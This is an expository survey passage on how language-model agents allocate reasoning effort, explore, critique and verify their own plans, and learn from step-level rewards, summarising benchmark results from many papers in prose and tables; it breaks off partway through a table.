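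There is stronger evidence that too much reasoning wastes money. On Terminal-Bench tasks that each model solved at every effort setting, raising effort from low to extra-high multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. Too little reasoning can also be expensive. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls on tasks that took it 5.4 calls at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

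Some of the extra effort went into checking, which did not always help. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's check. The low-effort run passed.

Small models can fail even after using all the reasoning they are allowed. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning reached its token limit on 164 of 165 GAIA questions, and no model in the test answered more than 12.1% correctly.

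### Exploring too little

An agent gathering information must balance exploiting the best option it has found so far against exploring others that may be better. The standard test of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average rewards.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 presses on each of 64 bandits. With ten buttons, the 9B and 27B models tried only 65% of the buttons on average, and the 2B model tried 40%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%.

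The researchers then tested whether the 27B model could work out which button to press. They asked it to write out UCB, the rule that the UCT formula adapts for tree search, calculate a value for each button, and act on the result. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. But when its calculation was correct, it chose the best button among those it had already tried 58% of the time and the button with the highest value only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) This mismatch is known as the knowing-doing gap.

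When the researchers had every button tried once at the start, the 27B model performed almost as well as UCB. It could use the evidence well enough but did not collect it on its own. Reinforcement learning raised the share of buttons the 2B model tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for pressing untried buttons during training raised the share further, to about 70%.

Rewarding an agent for completing tasks can instead make it explore less. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Qwen3-4B explored unfamiliar environments without a set task. It found 28.5% of the important places, objects and states before training on task rewards, and 18.8% afterwards. An agent trained only to finish tasks may learn to skip anything that doesn't serve the task, whereas the bandit training rewarded finding better buttons.

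Later models still explore too little. In *OdysseyArena* (2026), researchers read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found limited exploration in 38. The agent typically settled on a mediocre strategy without testing alternatives. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on physical tasks that hid some of the necessary information. The models could reliably carry out the movements when they had that information. Each model's most common cause of failure was not obtaining the evidence it needed (38% to 41% of failures), followed by wrong decisions (25% to 34%).

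In web research, more exploration prevents only some failures. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined failures by eight search agents and found that only 22.8% occurred because the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence. In 25% of failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text. Agents that searched more had fewer failures from missing evidence, but a larger share of their failures came from mishandling candidate answers or ignoring a condition in the question.

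The knowing-doing gap is harder to track across models because the tests differ. When *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar bandit test with three buttons, Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and took the matching action in 41.6% of those. The model's main problem was working out the right choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared agents' beliefs with their actions in simple grid worlds. It concluded that some failures come from how agents turn available information into action, though its measurements could not identify the cause of each failure.

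### The same prompt can help or hurt

Prompting agents to reflect and plan more might help when they explore too little or act on poor plans. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four open models and four games. After each action, a reflection prompt had the model review its record and suggest an improvement. A planner prompt had it simulate up to three steps ahead and recommend the next action. The table gives the median score from three runs of each combination, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

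| Model and game | No added prompts | Reflection and planner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, rock paper scissors | 22.20 (21.55 to 25.05) | 30 (27 to 37) |
| Llama 3 8B, two-armed bandit | 40.35 (37.45 to 41.65) | 34 (30 to 35) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Messenger | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.10) | −1 (−1 to 1) |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, Messenger | −0.20 (−0.20 to −0.15) | 1 (−1 to 1) |

In Messenger, the player has to deliver a message without running into an enemy. Wong and colleagues attribute the large model's collapse to an overly cautious planner, which took such long detours around the enemy that it ran out of steps.

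The Messenger results are less certain because a follow-up in the same paper did not confirm Mistral Nemo's gain. Over five runs, the model reached the goal in 7.8% of games with both prompts and 7.0% without them, compared with 5.0% for random moves. Success rates that low are hard to reconcile with a median score of 1. The first two rows show a clear gain in one game and a clear loss in another, and they are more reliable because the ranges with and without the prompts do not overlap.

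The loss on the bandit task came from exploring too much. The model kept receiving prompts with advice to alternate between the two machines, even after one had clearly paid better. With only two options, a few tries are enough to find the better one, and a general instruction to keep exploring wastes the remaining tries. More planning also did not close the gap between knowing a solution and carrying it out. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, models could recite the seven-move solution when asked, but as agents they averaged 30 moves without finishing.

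### Training an agent to choose when to plan

No fixed amount of planning suits every situation, so an agent should ideally choose for itself when to plan. Paglieri and colleagues first tried asking models to "plan only when necessary", but the models often ended up always planning or never planning. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, first to imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which had replanned every 2 to 12 steps. The smaller model then played the game itself and learned from the rewards. At every step, it could write a new plan before acting or act immediately.

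| Training | Score when it never plans | Score when it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Without examples to imitate, the agent performed worse when it was free to plan. After both training stages, the 8B model scored slightly higher than the untrained 70B model did at the best planning frequency in the earlier table, and used 85% fewer tokens. The 8B model had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on this game.

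The agent must still judge its own plan before deciding whether to replan, because its instructions tell it to write a new plan if the current one is "outdated or needs changes" and otherwise to carry on. Suppose the current plan has a 30% chance of success, a new one would have a 60% chance, and the effort of replanning is equivalent to losing 5 percentage points. The agent should replan, because the net gain is 25 points. But if it wrongly believes that the current plan has a 70% chance, it will carry on. Extra planning ability won't correct this false acceptance, because the agent never uses that ability. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner's reply saw no reason to change course. The search agents in *SearchAuditor* made an average of 16.7 further tool calls after their critical error.

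Training improved this judgment only modestly. GPT-5 mini reviewed the fully trained Crafter agent's plans and found that the agent completed 20% within 15 steps and dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as the appearance of a monster. The other 39% fit neither group. After imitation alone, the agent completed 16% within 15 steps and dropped 35% for a good reason.

### Adaptive effort on current models

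Current models also struggle to choose how much reasoning a task needs. When Sun and colleagues had models pick a reasoning level from the task description, the results were not consistently better than a random choice. So the earlier finding that prompting alone does not teach an agent when to think still holds, at least when the agent decides before starting the task.

Using an outside check to decide when to raise the effort level worked better. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and retried at the highest only if a correctness check failed. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 76.1% to 83.0%, at 9% lower cost. Part of the gain probably comes from having a second attempt, which the fixed high-effort runs did not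 get. The method also needs a reliable check of the finished work, which many real tasks lack.

Other systems give the decision to a separate model. *Ares* (2026) uses a small language model that reads the history and predicts the lowest effort suitable for the next step. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, instead learn from what happens later in the task. During training, they save the state at a chosen step and finish the task twice from there, once with a short reasoning allowance for that step and once with a long one. A small controller learns to predict the difference. It chooses long reasoning when

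Q + λG − p₁O − p₂H ≥ 0

Here Q is the predicted gain in the quality of the final result, and G is the predicted saving in total processing, which can be positive if careful thought now avoids repairs later. The constant λ weights that saving. O measures how much of the remaining budget the extra reasoning would take, and H measures how far the budget would then fall short of what later steps need. The controller learns the penalty weights p₁ and p₂.

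On 126 programming problems, the agent solved 93 with this controller, 92 when it always used long reasoning and 86 when it always used short reasoning. The controller used about half as many tokens as constant long reasoning. Shuffling the training results so that they no longer matched the right states reduced the number solved to 83, which suggests that the controller had learned something about when reasoning helps.

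The advantage did not appear in every test. Always using long reasoning did better on one of three memory tests (83.9% against 81.3%), and the three policies' success counts differed by at most one on 40 customer-service conversations. Each type of task also needs its own controller, and the training method works only where developers can restore an earlier state and run the task again.

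## Reviewing and revising plans: self-critique, reflection and external checks

An agent that decides to replan must still identify what is wrong with its current plan. In self-critique, the model writes a critique of its own plan and then revises it. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this works, and their results depend largely on what evaluates the plan.

### The critique loop

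Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) write their self-critique loop as a short algorithm in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. It takes a problem and a maximum number of revisions, and starts with an empty history.

1. The model reads the problem and the history, and writes a plan.
2. In a separate call, the same model reads the problem and the plan, and writes a critique that ends in a verdict.
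3. If the verdict is "correct", the loop stops and returns the plan.
4. Otherwise, the program adds the plan and the critique to the history and goes back to step 1. When it reaches the limit, it returns the last plan.

A false acceptance in step 3 ends the loop with a wrong plan. A false rejection throws away a right plan, and the replacement may be worse. In this version, all the feedback comes from the model. Other versions get the verdict from an outside source, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a program that checks plans.

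### Reflexion

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to whole attempts at a task. An agent, often a ReAct agent, tries the task, and an evaluator scores the trajectory. After a failure, the model reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short note on what went wrong. The agent then starts again with the note in its prompt. It usually keeps only the last one to three notes, and the model's weights never change.

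In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, found a mug on desk 1, and then tried to use a lamp at desk 2, where there was none. After failing, it wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded. Over repeated attempts, agents that wrote notes completed 130 of 134 games. Agents that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

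The evaluator was different in each kind of task:

- On HotpotQA, a program compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it was right.
- In ALFWorld, the game reported when a task was complete. In the best version, a hand-written rule triggered a note when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.
- For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own, and the computer ran them.

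The programming results come closest to self-evaluation because the model writes its own tests, although running them still produces real evidence. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4's success rate rose from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80% to 77%, probably because the model's tests missed more errors. About 16% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

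Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion with parts of the method removed, on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single try and 68% with both tests and notes. The rate stayed at 60% with tests alone and fell to 52% with notes alone, because without tests the agent couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. Reflexion brought no clear gain in the simulated web shop, where the notes were unhelpful and the researchers stopped after four attempts.

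### With and without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much such gains depended on an outside check of the answer. In one condition, a program stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA.

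| Model and test | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

If a model revises only the answers that an answer key marks wrong, its accuracy can't fall, because it never changes a right answer. On multiple-choice questions, the key also rules out one option each time the model is wrong. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

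Huang and colleagues raised two further objections to earlier successes. The first concerned the number of responses a method generates. On GSM8K, several copies of a model that debated each problem and produced nine responses in total reached 83.0%, while a simple majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The second was that some critique prompts contained instructions missing from the original request. On a writing task with required words, a published method had raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. A clearer first request scored 81.8% with no critique, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

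### Finding an error and fixing it

A model has to find an error before it can fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning by PaLM 2, a Google model, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one chain, the model left out "hypochlorite" when sorting four words alphabetically. Such errors are easy for people to see, and human annotators almost always agreed on where they were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, located the error correctly in only 52.9% of cases.

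The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location and had it redo the chain from that step. Depending on the task, 18% to 44% of wrong answers became right, and at most 11% of right answers became wrong. With a randomly chosen location, only 5% to 22% of wrong answers became right, and 7% to 16% of right answers became wrong.

Even an accurate critic can lower an agent's accuracy if the first answers are already good. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, correction fixed 43.9% of wrong answers but made 6.7% of right ones wrong. At these rates, an agent that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. In simulations with less accurate critics, gains exceeded losses on most tasks once the critic correctly located the error about 60% to 70% of the time, a rate GPT-4 did not reach.

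### False acceptance in planning

Planning puzzles allow a stricter test, because a program can check every plan. The best-known is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. Researchers describe such puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A PDDL domain file lists each action with its preconditions, which must be true before the action, and its effects. A program called VAL uses these rules to check whether a plan reaches the goal.

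Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. It solved 40 with a single plan, 55 when it critiqued itself for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when VAL, an external plan validator, supplied the critiques. GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 wrong plans from the self-critique loop.

That 84% overstates the error rate of a single check, because the loop stops at the first plan the model accepts. The same group measured single checks in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 wrong Blocksworld plans (18.6%) and rejected 24 of 155 correct ones (15.5%). As with retried tasks, this moderate rate of false acceptance becomes serious with repetition. Over 15 independent checks of wrong plans, the chance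 of accepting at least one is about 95%.

GPT-4 made the opposite error in Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the structure of Blocksworld but renames its actions and conditions with words such as "succumb" and "pain". It rejected 100 of 103 right plans and accepted 2 of 397 wrong ones. Its self-critique loop solved none of these problems, compared with 4% for its first answers.

Stechly and colleagues then tested how much the content of a critique matters. They compared loops in which a sound verifier identified the first error with a simpler method, in which GPT-4 answered the same prompt repeatedly, from scratch, until the verifier accepted an answer. Both methods allowed 15 tries.

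| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Verifier names the error | Verifier only accepts or rejects fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit came from making many guesses and checking them with a sound verifier. In Blocksworld, though, naming the error added 19 percentage points, so a specific and correct critique can help.

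### A critique that follows the rules

Bohnet and colleagues retested self-critique with models from October 2024. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's first plans were correct 49.8% of the time. Self-critique raised this to 85.5%, and taking the majority verdict of five critiques per plan raised it to 89.3%. When the plan validator VAL replaced the model's verdict, accuracy was 91.5%, so majority voting on the model's own critiques achieved nearly the same gain as external checking.

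The critique prompt requires the model to validate a plan much as VAL does, by looking up each action's preconditions, checking whether they hold, and writing down the resulting state.

#### Checking a plan by hand

Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and B are on the table. The hand is empty, and the goal is to have A on B. A model proposes three actions: unstack C from A, pick up A, and stack A on B.

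| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A: yes. Nothing is on C: yes. Hand is empty: yes. | The hand holds C, and nothing is on A | C in the hand, A and B on the table |
| Pick up A | A is on the table: yes. Nothing is on A: yes. Hand is empty: **no**. | None | Unchanged |
| Stack A on B | Nothing is on B: yes. Hand holds A: **no**. | None | Unchanged |

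The plan fails at its second action because the hand still holds C. A reviewer who reads the plan quickly may miss this, because each action seems sensible and the last one describes the goal. Writing out the state after the first action makes the error obvious and shows the repair, which is to put C on the table before picking up A.

#### Removing the instructions

Bohnet and colleagues tested how removing parts of the prompt affected results on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. The first plans were right about 56% of the time with every version of the prompt. Each row below also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

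| Critique prompt | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight worked examples and five votes | 84.6% |
| No voting | 79.7% |
| No worked examples | 79.5% |
| No domain definition | 74.4% |
| No numbered steps for checking an action | 64.0% |
| No instruction to verify each action | 57.5% |

The last version still asks the model to evaluate the plan carefully and to reason step by step, but it improves on the first plans by little more than a percentage point. The number of model calls suggests that the model was accepting wrong plans early, as GPT-4 had done in 2023. Each round takes two calls, one for the plan and one for the critique. For the 1,000 problems, the model made about 6,100 calls with the full prompt but no worked examples, or three rounds per problem, and about 3,400 calls with the shortest prompt, or 1.7 rounds per problem.

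Voting reduces false acceptances further. Even two votes gave 84.5%, because the researchers counted a tie as a rejection, so a plan needed both votes to pass. If each critique independently accepted 20% of wrong plans, both would accept only 4% of them. Critiques by one model tend to share mistakes, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

Besides changing the prompt from the 2023 experiments, Bohnet and colleagues also gave the planner 16 worked examples instead of one and used newer models. With the same critique prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. But the tests with shorter prompts kept the model and planning examples the same, so they show that the critique instructions alone can determine whether the loop helps.

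### Disguised, harder and ordinary tasks

Self-critique helped less on several other puzzles, including Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid, which involves finding keys and crossing rooms.

| Puzzle | First plan | Self-critique | Sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
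| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, with voting | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

On the disguised puzzles, a perfect checker did no better than the model's own critiques. The main obstacle was writing a correct plan in the first place, which a better critic wouldn't help with. But on Blocksworld with up to seven blocks, the sound verifier added another 13 points. The model's most common checking error was accepting incorrect plans.

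These checks depend on information that ordinary tasks rarely provide. A Blocksworld prompt contains every rule, the complete starting state and an exact goal. The agent repairing auth.ts has none of these, and no list of preconditions and effects for an edit, so it can't work out the next state by applying rules. It has to predict what will happen and compare the prediction with what it observes.

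*As Expected?* (2026) builds an agent around that comparison. Before an action that changes something, the model writes down what it expects to observe. Afterwards, it judges whether the observation matches and stops the current plan if it doesn't. Qwen3.6-Flash judged correctly in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) but only 44 of 68 hard ones (65%), which required interpreting changes in objects or in how they relate to each other.

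Mathematical answers are also difficult to check without formal rules. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a language model used to verify answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. On a different test, the specialised model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

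### What sound verifiers check

A sound verifier never accepts a plan that violates the property it checks, but it may accept one that fails in other ways. The table compares two such verifiers to tests, which are sound only for the cases they run.

| Checker | What acceptance establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | Every precondition holds, and the last state meets the goal | Whether the rules and goal describe the real situation |
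| Tests | The program gives the expected result in each tested case | Every other case, and whether the expected results are right |
| Proof checker | Every step of the proof follows from the stated rules | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |

If the domain file for a delivery problem omits the fact that a road is closed, VAL will accept a plan that uses that road. VAL also accepts a needlessly long plan unless the researcher sets a limit. Tests are an even weaker check, as Reflexion's results on MBPP showed.

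#### Turning errors into instructions

A validator can also supply the content of a critique. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, convert its error reports into corrective instructions in plain language. For the plan in the hand check, an instruction might explain that the model can't pick up A because its hand is not empty. A second program infers which goal the planned actions seem to serve and reports a problem if that goal differs from the real one. The model gets up to five rounds to revise.

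| Model | Blocksworld alone | Blocksworld with feedback | Disguised alone | Disguised with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100.0% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

The size of the Blocksworld gain is uncertain because, in a separate comparison in the same paper, GPT-4o started from 53.3% and again reached 69.5%, a gain half as large. The results on the disguised problems fit the pattern in Bohnet and colleagues' work. Exact feedback helped DeepSeek-R1 considerably but did little for models that could solve none of these problems alone.

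#### Checked simulators and proofs

Developers can also check the simulator that an agent uses to look ahead. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), an agent scored 7.5 when it planned with a program that reproduced its environment exactly, the same as when it planned with the real rules. It scored 5.0 when it followed a simple rule without looking ahead, and 0.0 when it relied on a language model's unchecked predictions of the next states. The comparison exaggerates the harm from bad predictions, because some of the language model's replies were unreadable and the agent looked only two steps ahead with it instead of three.

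Proof checkers provide an external check for mathematics. A sound checker rejects every faulty proof, so letting an agent make more attempts adds no risk of accepting one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

### Current models on planning benchmarks

The newest models write much better plans than the ones in the early dispute. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems from eight domains of an international planning competition. Some involved hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps, whereas the older PlanBench tests have at most five blocks and 16 steps. The models used no tools, and VAL checked each plan. They compared the results with those of Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 competition.

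| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 solved none. The best model now solves only 6% fewer problems when the names are disguised. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names.

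These results cover writing plans, not judging them. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary problems, and the validator VAL, not Gemini, identified those failures. A user without a validator would need another way to find them.

Current models also vary in how well they plan unaided. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on its own across four PlanBench tasks. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the paper's PDDL-based system, with which it scored 100% on three tasks and above 90% on the fourth.

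#### Checking a finished plan and judging an unfinished one

Planning may also involve two abilities that improve at different rates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some asked whether an action was possible, what state would follow it, or whether a plan was valid. Others asked whether a situation could ever be reached, or which facts must become true in every successful plan. The answers best fitted a formula with two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂:

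P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties for the two abilities, and σ converts a difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two numbers are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 18%.

Models got better at checking actions and following changes of state with greater size and longer reasoning, but barely better at judging what is reachable. Giving them files for recording a systematic search did not raise overall accuracy above ordinary step-by-step reasoning for seven of the eight models where the set-up worked. The largest models had 27 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the strongest current ones.

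This division could explain why self-critique works on finished Blocksworld plans. The model can check such a plan one action at a time, without judging what else might be possible. Scoring in a tree search is harder because the scorer must estimate whether an unfinished plan can still reach the goal.

### Written lessons that do not change behaviour

Reflexion's notes helped an agent retry the same task. A stricter test is whether written lessons improve an agent's decisions in later games, where the exact positions are new. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, ran this test with four agent designs that learn from repeated play, for example by saving written strategies. The agents played Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat before it reaches the edge of the board. The researchers compared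 the agents with 32 human players.

Wins were too rare to show learning, because no agent won any of the last ten games analysed and the median human won at most two. Guo and colleagues therefore scored individual moves. Each game has a tempting greedy move, such as turning over the most discs in Othello. The researchers rated every legal move with a solver, a search or a formula, and counted how often players chose a better move when the greedy one was not the best.

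Most people improved. All 12 Four in a Row players chose the solver's best move more often by the end, and all nine CircleCat players got better at lengthening the cat's escape route. The agents sometimes improved for a few games and then got worse. The paper does not name the language model the agents used, so a stronger model might do better.

The saved strategies were often sensible, but the agents failed to apply them. In Othello, one agent correctly noted that it needed a move to keep its later options open. It then ran out of legal moves, had to pass twice, and lost 11–25. In Four in a Row, another agent announced an immediate win but had worked out the next board position wrongly. The game continued, and the agent lost.

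In CircleCat, an agent's notes already included advice to close the exits shared by several escape routes. But the agent waited until the cat was next to the edge, blocked one exit, and lost. It added to its notes, then made much the same mistake in the next game, and the cat escaped through the same square. The notes grew by 14% over those two games. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agent needed a short rule tied to a recognisable situation, such as closing the top exits as soon as the cat enters the upper part of the board.

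## Scoring individual steps: process reward models

Guo and colleagues could rate each move in their games by comparing it with the output of a solver, a search or a formula. Most agent developers have no such reference. They learn only whether the whole attempt succeeded and must then work out how much each step helped or hurt, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A process reward model addresses this problem by scoring each step.

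### One result for many steps

Successful and failed attempts both contain a mix of right and wrong steps. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled every step in 1,000 agent trajectories. On GAIA, 12% of the steps in successful attempts were wrong, and 27% of the steps in failed attempts were right. In simulated customer service, the figures were 8% and 47%.

Even so, much training treats all the steps of an attempt alike. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and every step of attempt i gets the credit

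Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where Rᵢ is the outcome reward. If four of eight attempts succeed, every step in those four gets about +1, including the wrong ones, and every step in the other four gets about −1. If all eight fail, every step gets 0 and the agent learns nothing about the task. This is common early in training. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, trained a small model on ALFWorld, and in the first round every attempt failed on 9 of the 16 tasks. In a simulated web shop, every attempt failed on 14 of 16.

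Long tasks make the problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns per task. If a wrong tool call on turn 3 ruins an attempt, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

Zhang defines the credit due to a step as a comparison:

Δ = E[R(τ with a) − R(τ with a′)]

Both attempts start from the same state and continue under the same rules, but one takes the agent's action a and the other takes an alternative a′. The credit for a therefore depends on the choice of a′. For example, opening the right file earns credit compared with deleting the tests, but none compared with opening the same file by another command. If a developer can restore the earlier state exactly and run both branches, the average difference between them is an unbiased estimate of Δ. PORA's controller learned when to reason at length from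 such paired runs.

Text logs of past attempts, however many there are, may not reveal even whether a step helped or did harm. Suppose a web agent sometimes clicks "Retry" and sometimes "Continue", the log omits the screen it saw, and every attempt succeeds. One possibility is that "Retry" was essential when the page showed an error, and either button would have worked otherwise. Another is that "Continue" was essential when the page had loaded properly, and either button would have worked after an error. The logs are identical in both cases, but if errors appear half the time, choosing "Retry" instead of "Continue" raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second. Zhang uses an abstract version of this example to prove the result.

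### Three meanings of a good step

A step may be good because it is correct in itself, because it raises the chance of success, or because it was useful given what the agent knew at the time. Suppose that before editing auth.ts, the agent searches the project for other files that call its login function. The search correctly lists those files, but the bug is in auth.ts itself. The agent had good reason to search, but doing so used up part of its step limit and context window, so its chance of finishing fell slightly, say from 80% to 79%.

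If the agent had misspelled the function's name, the search might still have returned the faulty line by luck. If it had repeated the correct search, the command would still have been correct but would have returned nothing new.

| Is the step good? | Correct search, no bug found | Misspelled search, bug found by luck | Correct search, run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in itself | Yes | No | Yes |
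| Raises the chance of success | No | Yes | No |
| Useful given what the agent knew | Yes | No | No |

Penalising the first search during training discourages exploration, and rewarding the second encourages carelessness. Much of the disagreement between step scores arises because methods measure different rows of this table.

### Where step scores come from

#### Human labels

The most direct method is to have people label each step. The best-known collection of these labels, PRM800K, covers about 800,000 steps from mathematical solutions, each labelled good, neutral or bad. A model trained on these labels predicts them for new steps. Its scores mostly measure whether a step is correct in itself.

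Labelling steps takes a lot of expert time, and the labels still contain mistakes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) reports that PRM800K's labellers qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time. Agent trajectories are harder to label because the annotator also has to understand the tools, the observations and any company policy the agent must follow. Two experts labelled each trajectory in *AgentProcessBench*, which covers about 1% as many steps as PRM800K.

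Annotators can also misjudge a step by trusting the reasoning written beside it. *GroundEval* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and therefore evaluates only what an outside observer can check, such as recorded actions.

#### Success rates of sampled continuations

A developer can avoid human labels by defining the score of a step as a probability. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the score of step k is

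rₖ = P(correct final answer | q, s₁, …, sₖ)

where q is the question and s₁ to sₖ are the steps so far. A dataset called Math-Shepherd estimates this by cutting a solution off after step k, having a model finish it several times, and counting how many of the continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the score is 0.75.

This takes a lot of computation. Eight continuations after each of 20 steps require 160 runs for a single trajectory, and the estimates are still rough. When the true probability is 0.5, the standard error with eight continuations is about 0.18.

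The score also measures the chance of success rather than whether the step is correct. A wrong step can score well because a capable model may notice the mistake later and repair it. A correct step on a very hard problem can score near zero because the model rarely solves the problem from there.

This method is harder to use with agents because it has to return to the same point many times and, as in a tree search, the agent can't undo some of its actions. Zhang warns that giving a model the earlier text again does not restore external files, accounts and web pages. Continuations from a partly restored state measure the wrong thing, and running more of them doesn't fix this.

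#### Labels computed from planning problems

In a formal planning problem, a program can work out the value of an action exactly. Pisano and Navigli used this to create 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 PDDL domains. At each state, their program samples some random actions, scores them, and then follows the best plan to the next state. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan supplies the scores:

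| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Impossible in the current state | 0 |
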